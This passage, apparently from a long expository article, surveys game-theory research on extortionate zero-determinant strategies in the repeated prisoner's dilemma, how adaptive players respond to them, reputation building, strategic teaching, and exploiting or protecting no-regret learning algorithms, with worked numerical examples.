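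Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen (2013), in *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance*, describe both kinds of strategy with two numbers. The slope, 1/χ, is how much Y's score rises for each extra point X gets. The baseline is the score the strategy gets against a copy of itself. Two generous players get 3 each, while two extortioners get 1 each because each one's surplus can be three times the other's only if both are zero.

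### Refusing the offer

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and neither gets anything if the other rejects the proposal. Press and Dyson argue that the repeated prisoner's dilemma becomes this game when X knows about extortion and Y understands that X has a strategy she could change. X's choice of χ is the proposal. At χ = 3 the two surpluses add up to 3.64, and X offers Y a quarter of the total. Y accepts by cooperating and rejects by defecting, which reduces both surpluses to zero.

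Whether Y should refuse depends on whether X can still change her strategy. Press and Dyson imagine her setting her rule and then going to lunch. Refusing then achieves nothing, and Y loses 0.91 points a round by doing it. If X can still change her strategy, he can hope that she will lower χ. Suppose he defects for 100 rounds, and X then switches to tit-for-tat and both cooperate. He has lost 91 points by refusing, but he now earns 1.09 more a round than under extortion, so he recovers the loss in 84 rounds.

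If there is a good chance that X will give way and the game is long enough, refusing makes sense even if Y cares only about his own score, because he can expect to gain more later than he loses at first. Y might also refuse in order to punish X, even if he hurts himself by doing so. The writer William Poundstone described refusal this way in Press and Dyson's Edge discussion, and said that game theory rules out such behavior.

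X faces a similar calculation. While Y refuses, she earns 1 a round instead of 3.73. If she conceded full equality, she would earn 3, only 0.73 less than she hoped for. A player who is convinced that the other will never give in should therefore give in, X by conceding and Y by cooperating. Each wants to appear stubborn, but X loses three times as much as Y while the standoff lasts. Press and Dyson advise her to watch for signs of refusal, such as scores that fail to improve, and then to consider lowering χ, perhaps all the way to 1.

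This is consistent with the result that a longer memory doesn't help Y, because that result assumes an X who looks back only one round. If X watches Y for hundreds of rounds and then lowers χ, she is using a much longer memory. Shulman suggests describing any player with a theory of mind this way, as someone who follows one long-memory strategy that looks like different short-memory strategies at different times.

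The comparison with the ultimatum game is imperfect because the responder in that game sees exactly what he is being offered, while Y has to work out from many rounds that there is an offer at all, and that it is a poor one. As Hilbe and colleagues point out, no single selfish move identifies an extortioner. Tit-for-tat also defects after a defection, and a forgiving player who sometimes makes mistakes also occasionally defects after mutual cooperation.

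### What "dominate" means

Press and Dyson's title claims that the game contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent. In game theory, one strategy dominates another if it does at least as well against every opponent and better against some. Extortion doesn't dominate tit-for-tat. If X plays the χ = 3 strategy against tit-for-tat and opens with a defection, the two may take turns exploiting each other for a few rounds, but eventually both defect forever. X finishes 5 points ahead and averages 1 point per round. If she had played tit-for-tat, opening with cooperation, she would have averaged 3.

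Shulman, a mathematician, wrote his blog post because he was annoyed at how people were reading the paper. He admired the mathematics but objected to claims that the new strategies "trump" tit-for-tat or that unfairness wins after all. Tit-for-tat earned its reputation through high total scores, not by winning matches. Extortioners do outscore their opponents, but often in matches where both sides score poorly. He cited Stewart and Plotkin's tournament of about 20 strategies. Except for always defect, an extortioner with χ = 2 won the most matches and scored the fewest points. A generous strategy with χ = 2 scored slightly more than generous tit-for-tat, which forgives some defections and outscored ordinary tit-for-tat by about five percentage points.

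Shulman is right about this, and never falling behind is a poor measure of success, since always defecting achieves it too. Extortion does have an advantage against a single adaptive opponent, the situation Press and Dyson describe. If X always defects, an adaptive Y learns to defect, and X gets 1 per round. If she plays tit-for-tat or a generous strategy and he learns to cooperate, she gets 3. If she extorts with χ = 3 and he learns to cooperate, she gets 3.73.

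The evolutionary game theorists Karl Sigmund and Martin Nowak had a further "quibble" about the title in the Edge discussion with Press and Dyson. Evolution takes place in populations, and a single player like Y adapts rather than evolves. As a successful extortioner in a population gains imitators, she meets more opponents who hold her surplus at zero.

### The temptation to take more

Once extortion has led Y to cooperate every round, X can raise her score from 3.73 to 5 a round by switching to constant defection. But Y then gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so he will eventually stop cooperating, and both will end up with 1. Compared with continued extortion, X gains 1.27 a round until Y adjusts and loses 2.73 a round afterward. Hilbe and colleagues, in the 2012 paper that gave the short proof, conclude that extortioners must be "stubborn" to have lasting success.

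Always cooperating is a best response to extortion, but extortion is not a best response to always cooperating, so the two strategies are not a Nash equilibrium. By the folk theorem, two forward-looking players could still sustain this unequal division, with averages of 3.73 and 1.91, in equilibrium if each threatened to defect forever once the other departed from it. But an adaptive Y makes no threats, so X has to commit herself to the arrangement.

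D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that people tried to extort each other but succeeded only in games where extortionate strategies are part of a Nash equilibrium. In other games, their attempts made cooperation break down.

X must therefore neither give in while Y refuses to cooperate nor demand more once he does. She can ensure this by going to lunch and leaving her rule in place, provided she really can't change it while she is away. If Y understands the game, she must also convince him that she can't.

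### A treaty between informed players

If both players know about ZD strategies, the treaty that Press and Dyson suggested, in which each sets the other's score to 3, requires much less self-restraint. Both could use the equalizer (1, 1/3, 1, 2/3). If X then secretly breaks the treaty and always defects, Y cooperates in half of the rounds. X gets 5 in those rounds and 1 in the others, so X's average is still 3, while Y's falls to 0.5.

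Under the terms Press described in Press and Dyson's Edge discussion, a player whose score drops may lower the other's by the same amount for the same length of time, and must then restore it. Y can't follow these terms exactly in this example, because he has lost 2.5 a round and an equalizer can't push X's score below 1. He can lower her score by at most 2 a round, so he would have to continue for 25% longer. The penalty doesn't reduce his own score as long as she has gone back to setting it at 3. His threat is therefore more believable than a threat to defect forever, which would hurt both of them.

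Press stressed two differences between the treaty and tit-for-tat. The treaty gives both players 3, whereas two tit-for-tat players can end up well below 3, depending on how the game began. Tit-for-tat also retaliates in the next round. Under the treaty, a player who notices a drop in his score has time to check that it wasn't bad luck, complain and negotiate, because he can still collect the full penalty later.

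The treaty has a weakness that Press didn't discuss. Neither player can gain by breaking it, but neither loses until the other responds, so a player who cares only about outscoring her opponent could break it. The treaty therefore depends on penalties, and both players must know how to impose them. X also has no reason to offer these terms to an adaptive Y who would cooperate for a score of 1.91. She has a reason only if Y can refuse extortion and she can't convince him that she will never change her rule.

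## Why an adapting player gives in, and which players do not

Extortion benefits X only if Y comes to cooperate. Against her χ = 3 rule, always cooperating would earn him 1.91 a round instead of 1, but an adaptive Y doesn't know this. Suppose he starts by always defecting, tries small changes to his four probabilities of cooperating, and keeps those that raise his long-run average. He might reach full cooperation, or he might get stuck at a strategy that no small change improves.

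### The first step

While both players keep defecting, the only one of Y's four probabilities that has any effect is his probability of cooperating after mutual defection. The other three apply after outcomes that never occur.

Suppose Y cooperates once while X is defecting. He gets 0 instead of 1. In the next round Y defects again, and X cooperates with probability p3 = φ(χ + 4). If she does, he gets 5 instead of 1, and she continues to cooperate with probability p2 each round. On average she cooperates for p3/(1 − p2) = (χ + 4)/(4χ + 1) rounds, since φ cancels out. With χ = 3 this is 7/13 of a round. Y therefore loses 1 point by cooperating and then gains an average of 4 × 7/13 = 2.15, for a net gain of 1.15. X gains 3.46, three times as much.

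Press and Dyson give the general formula for the gradient, meaning the rate at which Y's average rises as he begins to cooperate after mutual defection:

(T − S)(S + T − 2P) / ((P − S) + χ(T − P)).

With the usual payoffs this is 15/(4χ + 1), which is 1.15 at χ = 3 and 0.37 at χ = 10. Everything in the formula except S + T − 2P is positive, so that term determines the sign. Y therefore begins to cooperate only if S + T > 2P.

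An adapting player does not always give in to extortion. Suppose T, R, P and S are 5, 4, 3 and 0, so that S + T (5) is less than 2P (6), and X extorts with χ = 3. If Y cooperates once, he loses 3 points. X responds with 11/9 rounds of cooperation on average, each of which gives Y 2 extra points, or 2.44 in total. Y has a net loss of 0.56, so he goes back to defecting and stays there, although always cooperating would earn him 3.38 points a round instead of 3.

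Even with the usual payoffs, Y's average rises only from 1.00 to 1.10 if he raises his fourth probability from 0 to 0.1 against the χ = 3 rule with the largest φ. Over 100 rounds he can expect to gain 10 points, but chance typically moves the total by about 6 in either direction. He needs a few hundred rounds to be fairly sure that the change helped.

### The rest of the climb

Once Y sometimes cooperates, the other outcomes occur too, and his other probabilities begin to matter. The table shows one possible route against the same χ = 3 rule, where he raises his probabilities from 0 to 1 one at a time. His own move comes first in the labels.

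| Y after cc | after cd | after dc | after dd | X's average | Y's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.36 | 1.45 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2.92 | 1.64 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3.73 | 1.91 |

The remaining probability, for rounds after he has exploited X, no longer makes any difference because he has stopped defecting.

A real learner would probably change all four probabilities at once, and some may be easier for him to change than others. Press and Dyson simulated ten versions of Y, each with different weights for how easily he could change each probability. Each version took small steps that raised his score while X played an extortionate strategy with χ = 5. All ten ended with X at her maximum of 3.94 and Y at 1.59. Press and Dyson got the same result with many more learners, but they had no proof that it would always happen.

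### What has been proved

Press and Dyson conjectured that Y always has some rising path to the maximum. In *The Robustness of Zero-Determinant Strategies in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, Chen and Zinger (2014) pointed out that X can't safely leave her rule in place if other rising paths end at a lower peak, because Y might take one of them. They proved that every rising path leads to the maximum.

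Their theorem requires that the payoffs satisfy 2P < S + T < 2R and that X play a ZD strategy that makes the two scores rise together. Extortionate strategies, generous strategies and tit-for-tat all do this. Y must not stop adapting while a small change would still help him, or slow down so much that he never reaches his best score.

The proof uses the fact that X's rule ties the scores together, so whatever raises her score also raises Y's. Chen and Zinger took the slope of X's score with respect to one of Y's probabilities and showed that its sign depends on a product of factors. Each factor changes linearly with each of Y's other three probabilities, so its lowest value occurs at one of the eight combinations in which those three are each 0 or 1. Checking these eight cases is therefore enough, and none gives a negative value. Cooperating more after any outcome therefore never lowers Y's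 score, whatever he does after the others, so he cannot get stuck at a local maximum below his best possible score.

Chen and Zinger assumed that all rounds count equally. Miyagawa, Mamiya and Ichinose (2022), in *Adapting paths against zero-determinant strategies in repeated prisoner's dilemma games*, let Y value later payoffs less. The opening move then matters, so Y has a fifth probability to adjust. They proved that he still ends up cooperating from the first round on if S + T > 2P and a payoff in the next round is worth more than a certain fraction of the same payoff now. With the usual payoffs, that fraction is 1/2, the same threshold as for matches that may end at any time. Opening with cooperation can lower Y's score at first, but it becomes worthwhile once his other four probabilities have risen as far as they will go.

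Without the condition on the payoffs, a learner can get stuck at mutual defection. Mirani and McAvoy (2021), in *Payoff landscapes and the robustness of selfish optimization in iterated games*, simulated learners who always changed strategy in the direction that raised their payoff fastest. With the payoffs 5, 4, 3 and 0 from above, they had X play 100 different ZD strategies and started 100 learners at random points against each. Against every strategy, some learners ended at mutual defection, about 15% on average. Most reached the maximum, so the risk is mainly to a Y who starts close to always defecting.

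Learners can also stop improving too early when S + T is greater than 2R. With T, R, P and S at 7, 2, 0 and −1, players do better by roughly taking turns defecting than by always cooperating. Against one strategy that equalizes the scores, 84% of learners found the best pattern, worth 2.79 a round to each player. Some of the others settled for steady mutual cooperation, worth 2 a round.

The theorem also does not protect an X whose strategy is not ZD. Mirani and McAvoy give the example of (0.997, 0.005, 0.018, 0.015) with the usual payoffs. Y would earn 2.57 by always cooperating and 1.06 by always defecting, yet 61% of learners ended up always defecting. X then got 0.99 instead of the 3.29 she would get if Y always cooperated. Besides fixing the ratio of the surpluses, ZD strategies therefore make it easy for a simple learner to find the behaviour X wants.

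### A player who works out the rule

Y could try to avoid such traps by exploring more widely. Mirani and McAvoy tested learners who made random changes, increasing their size in stages. The learners' average score rose in about half of the 900 cases and fell in about 16%. A surer method is to estimate X's strategy and calculate the best response to it.

In principle, Y can estimate X's strategy simply by recording how often she cooperates after each of the four outcomes, making sure that each outcome occurs often enough. Her next move depends only on the last round, so he needs to choose one move for each outcome, which gives 16 rules that involve no chance. One of these is always among his best responses, and he can work out his average payoff under each. If X plays the non-ZD strategy above, Y will find that cooperation earns him 2.57 and will not get stuck at 1.06, and X will gain too.

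The problem is harder when one rule has to do well against several opponents at once. *Using a theory of mind to find best responses to memory-one strategies* (Glynatsi and Knight, 2020) showed that a memory-one player's average score against a known memory-one opponent is a ratio of two quadratic expressions in the player's four probabilities. At the best response, each probability is 0, 1 or a value where the slope of the average score is zero. A computer can in principle list all the combinations and compare them, but the algebra soon becomes too complex, so Glynatsi and Knight used Bayesian optimisation, a search method that chooses each new trial based on the results so far.

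They found the best memory-one response to each of 1,000 random pairs of opponents and measured its squared distance from the nearest strategy that fits the extortion formula. The median was 0.17, the mean was 0.34, and one case in twenty was above 1.05, so many of the best responses were clearly not extortionate. A small distance is weaker evidence that a response is extortionate, because tit-for-tat has a distance of 0 on this measure and always defect has only 0.06. In a further 152 trials, a strategy that also remembered each opponent's first two moves always did at least as well as the best memory-one rule, and often did better because it could tell the two opponents apart.

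None of this helps Y against an extortioner who can't change. Suppose he estimates X's strategy perfectly as (9/13, 0, 7/13, 0). All 16 rules give him a score on her line, and the best gives him 1.91, exactly what the learner who knew nothing about her ended up with. He only gets there sooner. To do better, he would have to know whether X might change her rule. He can't learn that from her four probabilities, because an X who would give way after a bad month has the same probabilities during that month as an X who never will.

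### Strategies that make greed expensive

The learners discussed so far care only about their own scores. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* points out that full cooperation with an extortioner also makes the outcome as unequal as possible, so a Y who minds unfairness may not cooperate fully. Even a selfish Y may have reason not to give in if X is the one who adapts.

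*Outlearning extortioners*, by Xingru Chen and Feng Fu, reverses Press and Dyson's set-up. Y now keeps to a fixed rule, while X plays an extortionate strategy and adjusts its two numbers, χ and φ, to raise her own score. Y's rule is "unbending" if φ has no effect on either player's average and X's average falls whenever she raises χ. Against such a rule, X will lower χ towards 1, where her surplus equals Y's.

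Every generous ZD strategy with a factor above 1 is unbending. If Y plays one, Y's rule keeps the two players' scores on one line and X's rule keeps them on another, so the scores must lie where the lines cross. As X raises χ, that point moves down Y's line and both players score less.

Another unbending strategy, PSO Gambler, came from a computer search for high-scoring rules. Its probabilities of cooperating are (1, 0.5217, 0, 0.1205). Y always cooperates after mutual cooperation, about half the time after X has exploited him, and never after he has exploited her. After mutual defection he cooperates only 12% of the time, so a run of mutual defection lasts about eight rounds on average before he tries again. An extortioner has to defect sometimes after mutual cooperation, and the greedier she is, the more often she sets off one of these runs.

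The table compares both strategies with a Y who always cooperates. The generous Y has a factor of 2. X's average comes first in each cell.

| X's χ | Y always cooperates | Y is generous | Y plays PSO Gambler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00, 3.00 | 3.00, 3.00 | 3.00, 3.00 |
| 2 | 3.50, 2.25 | 2.33, 1.67 | 1.99, 1.50 |
| 3 | 3.73, 1.91 | 2.20, 1.40 | 1.91, 1.30 |
| 10 | 4.13, 1.31 | 2.05, 1.11 | 1.84, 1.08 |

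Against the generous Y and against PSO Gambler, X scores less the more she demands, and most of the loss comes from the first increases in χ. Against PSO Gambler, raising χ from 1 to 2 lowers her score by a full point a round, while raising it from 3 to 10 lowers it by only 0.07. An X who starts out very greedy and adapts in small steps therefore gets little evidence that she should demand less.

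At χ = 3, Y scores 1.30 with PSO Gambler, 0.61 less than by giving in. Like outright refusal, this strategy is worthwhile for him only if X responds.

Akin (2013) had already described "good" strategies, which give both players the payoff for mutual cooperation when both use them. If one player switches to a strategy that pushes the other's payoff below that level, the switching player's own payoff falls too. Hilbe, Traulsen and Sigmund (2015), in *Partners or rivals?*, characterized "partner" strategies, which allow a fair split and penalize a co-player who prefers an unfair one. Chen and Fu added the question of where this pressure leads an extortioner who is learning.

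### When X can learn more than a lower χ

If X must stay extortionate, she can learn only how greedy to be, which makes things easier for Y. Chen and Fu (2023) gave X more freedom in *Steering control of payoff-maximizing players in adaptive learning dynamics*. They used the donation game, a prisoner's dilemma in which a cooperator pays a cost c to give the other player a benefit b. X learns two probabilities of cooperating, one for after Y has cooperated and one for after he has defected.

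If Y plays an unbending ZD strategy, X always learns to return his cooperation. If that strategy lies between extortion and generosity, she learns to cooperate unconditionally. Y then scores more than she does, because the line relating their scores has the same kind of slope as an extortioner's, but with a higher baseline.

Strategies like PSO Gambler are less reliable. Chen and Fu proved that returning Y's cooperation is X's best choice against all of them if b is at least 1.62 (the golden ratio) times c, but a learner who takes small steps may still not learn to do so. In one of their examples, with b = 4 and c = 1, Y plays (1, 0.75, 0, 0.3125), and X never cooperates after a defection. If she starts by returning his cooperation more than one time in seven, she learns to return it always, and both players average 3. If she starts below that, she learns to defect all the time, and she keeps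 defecting because he still often cooperates. She then averages 2.22, and Y averages −0.56, worse than the 0 he would get by defecting as well.

### Does the advantage go to whoever adapts less?

These results suggest that X gets the larger share when she keeps her strategy fixed and Y adapts, and that Y can get at least an equal share when he keeps his fixed and X adapts. The table shows tests of this with the usual payoffs. X adjusts only χ in the second row and can learn any strategy in the last.

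| X | Y | X's average | Y's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at χ = 3 | Adapts | 3.73 | 1.91 |
| Adapts | Fixed at PSO Gambler | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Fixed at χ = 3 | Fixed at PSO Gambler | 1.91 | 1.30 |
| Adapts | Fixed at always cooperate | 5.00 | 0.00 |

The last row is an exception to the rule, because Y doesn't adapt at all and X still learns to take everything. Win-stay-lose-shift also fails, though less obviously. Against a Y who always plays it, an extortionate X averages about 2.00 when χ is just above 1 and 2.36 when χ is 3, so X learns to demand more. *Outlearning extortioners* shows that win-stay-lose-shift is unbending only when S + T is less than 2P.

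So adapting less helps a player only if that player follows a fixed rule and benefits from the other's best response to it. Y could gain this advantage too, and would get the 3.73 if he committed himself to extortion with χ = 3 and X adapted. In the third row, both players commit, and each does worse than if either had given way.

*Outlearning extortioners* also tests what happens when both players adapt at once, again in the donation game. A single parameter sets how fast Y learns relative to X, from only X adapting to only Y adapting. At intermediate speeds, each player keeps responding to the other's changes, because a change that raises a player's payoff now can shift the game in the other player's favour later. Y could still bring about fair cooperation when he learned quickly, as long as he remained partly unbending. But in the equations for a Y who starts from a strategy like PSO Gambler,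 only two of his probabilities can change. However fast he learns, he always cooperates after mutual cooperation and never cooperates after exploiting X. Because these two responses are fixed in advance, the test doesn't show that a Y who is free to change his whole strategy could resist extortion.

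## Planning ahead against a learning rule

An extortionate X chooses one rule and keeps to it. If she knows or can guess how Y learns, she may do better with a plan that changes over time, for instance by accepting early losses to teach him something that benefits her later. Economists were studying such plans more than twenty years before Press and Dyson's paper. Computer scientists have since worked out how much X can gain from them and which ways of learning protect Y.

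### Building a reputation

Suppose a baker uses either good or cheap flour each day, and each day a new customer decides whether to buy her bread without knowing which flour she used. Good bread earns her 2 if it sells and loses her 1 if it doesn't. Cheap bread earns her 3 if it sells and 0 if it doesn't, so cheap flour pays better whatever the customer does. Customers want the bread only if it is more likely to be good than cheap. On a single day, she uses cheap flour, the customer doesn't buy, and she earns nothing.

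She would do better if she could commit publicly. If she promised good flour and couldn't break the promise, customers would buy and she would earn 2 a day. If she could commit to a lottery that picks good flour slightly more than half the time, they would still buy, and she would average almost 2.5. A player's Stackelberg value, named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, is the most she can secure by committing first when the other player responds optimally.

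Levine and Fudenberg (1989) showed in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* that a patient player can get nearly as much without a binding promise as she would by committing to her best fixed action. The other players only have to think it possible, however unlikely, that she will always take that action. MIT's lecture notes *Reputation Effects* explain that if she keeps taking the action, the others eventually expect it and respond accordingly.

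The baker's case shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose customers think there is a 1% chance that she is an honest baker who always uses good flour, and everyone can find out afterwards which flour she used. A customer stays away only if he thinks the chance of good flour is at most 50%. If she uses good flour that day, later customers at least double their estimate of the chance that she is honest, because an honest baker was certain to use it. Six doublings raise that estimate from 1% to 64%, after which everyone buys, so at most six customers stay away. She earns at least 1.82 a day over 100 days, and at least 1.98 over 1,000 days. A baker who cares only about profit can earn this much by imitating an honest one, so she cannot earn less in any equilibrium.

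The argument fails if customers can judge the flour only by buying the bread, because a customer who stays away cannot learn whether the baker is honest. Levine and Fudenberg therefore modified their result for games in which the players do not move at the same time.

Manea's *Reputation* contrasts the reputation result with an earlier folk theorem for one long-run player who meets a series of short-run players. A wide range of payoffs is possible in equilibrium if the short-run players know her type exactly, but a small doubt about her type is enough to rule out low payoffs.

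None of this helps X in the prisoner's dilemma if she meets a new Y every round. Whatever she commits to, his best response is to defect, so her best commitment is to defect too, and her Stackelberg value is 1. To get more, she needs a Y who stays long enough for her reactions to affect him.

### Strategic teaching

The baker's customers reason perfectly about probabilities. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2002), in *Sophisticated EWA Learning and Strategic Teaching in Repeated Games*, studied players who learn more crudely. An experience-weighted attraction (EWA) learner favours actions that have earned him high payoffs, and also gives some weight to the payoffs he would have earned from the actions he didn't choose. A "sophisticated" player knows that others learn this way. If she chooses her actions for their effect on what the others will learn, she is practising strategic teaching.

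A player can gain by predicting how others learn, even without trying to teach them. In the chapter *Behavioural Game Theory*, Camerer, Ho and Chong calculated how much people in seven experimental games would have gained by following a learning model's forecasts of the other players. For each game they fitted the model to the other six. The gain was 49.9% in a game where players pick numbers from 0 to 100 and the one closest to a set fraction of the average wins. The numbers fall from round to round, so a player who expects this can choose a better number. In five of the other games the gain was between 1.5% and 10.3%, and in the last, following the forecasts would have lowered earnings by 2.7%.

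These figures leave out any effect of the advice on how the others play later. The chapter describes that effect as small in most games, but a teacher's profit comes from it. *Strategic Teaching and Equilibrium Models of Repeated Trust and Entry Games* (2002) tested for teaching directly, using about 25,000 observations from 28 sessions of eight-period games. In its model, short-run players learn from experience, while long-run players either teach them or always behave honestly or aggressively. The model fitted the data only modestly better than a standard alternative without teaching. Terracol and Vaksmann (2009) found clearer signs of teaching in their experiment, where the more tenacious teachers reached their favourite outcome at their opponents' expense.

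### People against algorithms

The learners in these experiments were people, so nobody could be sure how they learned. Dürsch, Kolb and colleagues (2008) removed that doubt in *Rage Against the Machines* by having people play against computers that followed known learning rules. The experiment had 681 first-time players, 50 in a laboratory and the rest on the internet, and they could play again. They knew their opponent was a computer with a fixed algorithm, but not which algorithm.

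Each player ran a firm for 40 rounds in a Cournot market with one rival. The price was 109 minus the two firms' combined output (but never below 0), and each unit cost 1 to make. If both firms produce 36, neither can gain by changing its output alone, and each earns 1,296. If one firm commits to 54, its rival's best response is 27, and the leader earns 1,458 while the follower earns 729.

The table lists the five algorithms and the average outputs for internet players who could see the full history of play.

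| Algorithm | How the computer chose its output | Person's output | Computer's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response | Best reply to the person's last output | 52.0 | 27.8 |
| Fictitious play | Best reply to all the person's past outputs | 46.1 | 31.9 |
| Trial and error | Keep moving in the same direction while profit rises | 49.0 | 32.1 |
| Reinforcement | Favour outputs that have earned more | 47.5 | 35.7 |
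| Imitation | Copy whichever firm earned more last round | 46.4 | 48.4 |

People produced far more than 36 against every algorithm, and all the algorithms except the imitator cut their output somewhat in response. In a similar experiment in which people played each other, average output was about 9% below the equilibrium level. Here it was 33% above that level (17% in the laboratory, where players earned money for their profits). People may have thought that a machine would not retaliate, or they may have cared less about treating it fairly.

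Their gains were smaller than these outputs suggest. The players earned much more than the computers, except against the imitation program. But first-time players averaged slightly less than 1,296 even against the best-response, fictitious-play and trial-and-error programs. Those who came back did better than 1,296 against best response and fictitious play. The highest scores came mostly from luck against the reinforcement program. The best player averaged 2,117 because that program got stuck at an output of about 10.

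Imitation protected the computer from exploitation because, as long as the price is above cost, the firm with the higher output earns more. When a person raised output to lead, the computer copied that output in the next round, and the price fell for both firms. On average, people earned less than half as much against the imitator as against the best-response, fictitious-play and trial-and-error programs. The imitator earned more than the people did, but both sides made low profits.

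One player did better than a Stackelberg leader by repeating a cycle of four outputs against the best-response program. In a comment, the player wrote that they "tried to trick him". The cycle works as follows, ignoring the small random variation that Dürsch and colleagues added to the program.

| Person's output | Computer's output | Price | Person's profit | Computer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
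| 108 | 33 | 0 | −108 | −33 |
| 70 | 0 | 39 | 2,660 | 0 |
| 54 | 19 | 36 | 1,890 | 665 |
| 42 | 27 | 40 | 1,638 | 1,053 |

The person floods the market once, which drives the computer out for a round. The computer then returns gradually, and the person collects high profits before flooding the market again. The person averages 1,520 a round, compared with 1,458 for steady leadership. The best possible cycle (108, 68, 54, 41) would have earned only 2 more.

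### Regret

The computer averaged 421 a round over this cycle. If it had produced 26 every time against the same four outputs, it would have averaged 514. Its regret, the gap between what the best single action in hindsight would have earned and what it did earn, was therefore about 92 a round. The calculation keeps the person's outputs fixed, as if they did not depend on the computer's.

A no-regret learner is one whose regret per round shrinks to zero as the game goes on, whatever the opponent does. Many standard learning algorithms meet this condition, but the best-response program doesn't, because its regret stays at 92 a round for as long as the cycle lasts. If Y used one of the standard no-regret algorithms, could X still get more than her Stackelberg value?

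*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) first showed that she can always get at least nearly that much. She plays her Stackelberg action in every round, adjusted slightly so that the response she wants is strictly better for Y than any other. Y then loses at least a fixed amount each time he plays anything else. If he did so in a fixed share of the rounds, his regret would never shrink to zero, so he must settle on the response she wants. The proof assumes that Y has no action that some alternative always matches or beats.

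In some games X can get no more than her Stackelberg value. If the two payoffs always add up to the same total, for example, anything X gains beyond that value must come from Y, and a no-regret Y never loses that much. But when the players' interests partly coincide and Y has at least three actions, whether X can get more depends on how Y learns.

### A plan that beats commitment

Deng and colleagues give an example with two actions for X and three for Y. X's payoff comes first in each cell. The 0.1 stands for a small bonus that they allow to shrink as the game gets longer.

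| | Y plays Left | Y plays Mid | Y plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **X plays Top** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **X plays Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

X wants to play Bottom while Y plays Right. But if she commits to Bottom more than half the time, Y's best response is Mid, and she gets −2. If she plays Bottom half the time or less, she averages at most 0 whichever column Y chooses, so her Stackelberg value is 0.

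Y now keeps a running total of what each action would have earned him so far and always plays the action with the highest total. All three totals are equal at the start, and he plays Left first. X plays Top for five rounds, then Bottom for five.

| Round | X | Y | X's payoff | Y's payoff | Total for Left | Total for Mid | Total for Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Top | Left | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −1 | 0 |
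| 2 | Top | Left | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | −2 | 0 |
| 3 | Top | Left | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | −3 | 0 |
| 4 | Top | Left | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | −4 | 0 |
| 5 | Top | Left | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | −5 | 0 |
| 6 | Bottom | Left | 0 | −1 | −0.5 | −4 | 0 |
| 7 | Bottom | Right | 2 | 0 | −1.5 | −3 | 0 |
| 8 | Bottom | Right | 2 | 0 | −2.5 | −2 | 0 |
| 9 | Bottom | Right | 2 | 0 | −3.5 | −1 | 0 |
| 10 | Bottom | Right | 2 | 0 | −4.5 | 0 | 0 |

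X earns 8 points in ten rounds, 0.8 a round more than she could get by committing. The first five rounds earn her nothing, but they give Mid such a bad record that Y avoids it for the rest of the game, even though it is his best action from round 6 on. Timing matters, because if she kept playing Bottom after round 10, Mid would have the best record and she would lose 2 a round.

In a 1,000-round game with 500 of each action, she earns about 900 points. Her average approaches 1 as the bonus shrinks. Y has almost no regret. He ends the ten-round game with −0.5, and the best single action in hindsight would have given him 0. In the longer game the difference practically disappears.

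Y's rule is simplified, and a learner who follows it exactly can have large regret against other opponents. But Deng and colleagues proved that the plan works against any "mean-based" learner, one who hardly ever plays an action whose total is clearly lower than another's. Several popular no-regret algorithms are mean-based, including multiplicative weights, which shifts probability towards actions with higher totals, and EXP3, a version for learners who see only the payoff of the action they took.

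Finding the best plan against such a learner is harder than finding a profitable one. A mean-based Y responds only to the differences between his totals, so X can treat those differences as coordinates of a position that determines what he plays. In the example, one coordinate is Left's lead over Right and the other is Mid's lead over Right. Each round of Top moves Y by (+0.1, −1), and each round of Bottom moves him by (−1, +1). X wants the path that spends as much time as possible where his response gives her a high payoff. Deng and colleagues conjectured that the best path needs no more straight stretches than Y has actions, with X either following them once or repeating them, possibly at a larger scale each time. They left open how to compute the best path, even with unlimited computing time.

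### What protects a learner

Y could have noticed something was wrong by looking separately at the rounds where he played Right. X played Bottom in all four of them, so Mid would have given him a total of 4 points instead of 0. In the six rounds where he played Left, Right would have given him a total of 0 instead of −0.5. Replacing every Right with Mid and every Left with Right would therefore have gained him 4.5 points. This is his swap regret, the most he could have gained in hindsight by choosing one replacement for each of his actions. In the 1,000-round game his swap regret is about 450, although his ordinary regret is close to zero.

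A no-swap-regret learner is one whose swap regret per round shrinks to zero. Deng and colleagues proved that X can't average more than her Stackelberg value against such a learner in the long run. We can see why by sorting the rounds by what Y played. In the rounds where he played Right, X used Top and Bottom in certain proportions. If Y has no swap regret, Right must be nearly a best response to those proportions. X could have committed to the same proportions, so her average in those rounds can't exceed what the best commitment would give her. The same argument applies to each of his other actions.

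If Y has only two actions, ordinary no-regret learning already gives him this protection. Besides switching to one fixed action, the only change he could make is to exchange the two actions for each other. His gain from that is the gain from always playing the first plus the gain from always playing the second. If neither gain grows in proportion to the length of the game, their sum doesn't either.

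With more actions, Y needs the stronger guarantee of low swap regret. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) showed that, for any learning algorithm, if some sequence of payoffs leaves it with a swap regret of R, there is a game, perhaps with many actions for X, in which she can earn a total of R/2 more than her Stackelberg value would give her. Algorithms with low swap regret exist, and a known method can build one from any no-regret algorithm.

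The protection can take a long time to work. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which X's average falls towards her Stackelberg value only very slowly. It also notes that Y needs stronger conditions in games where players have private information or move several times in sequence. Avoiding swap regret does not always maximise a learner's earnings, either. According to *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023), in some games a player who faces a no-swap-regret learner never does worse, and sometimes does better, with an algorithm that avoids only ordinary regret.

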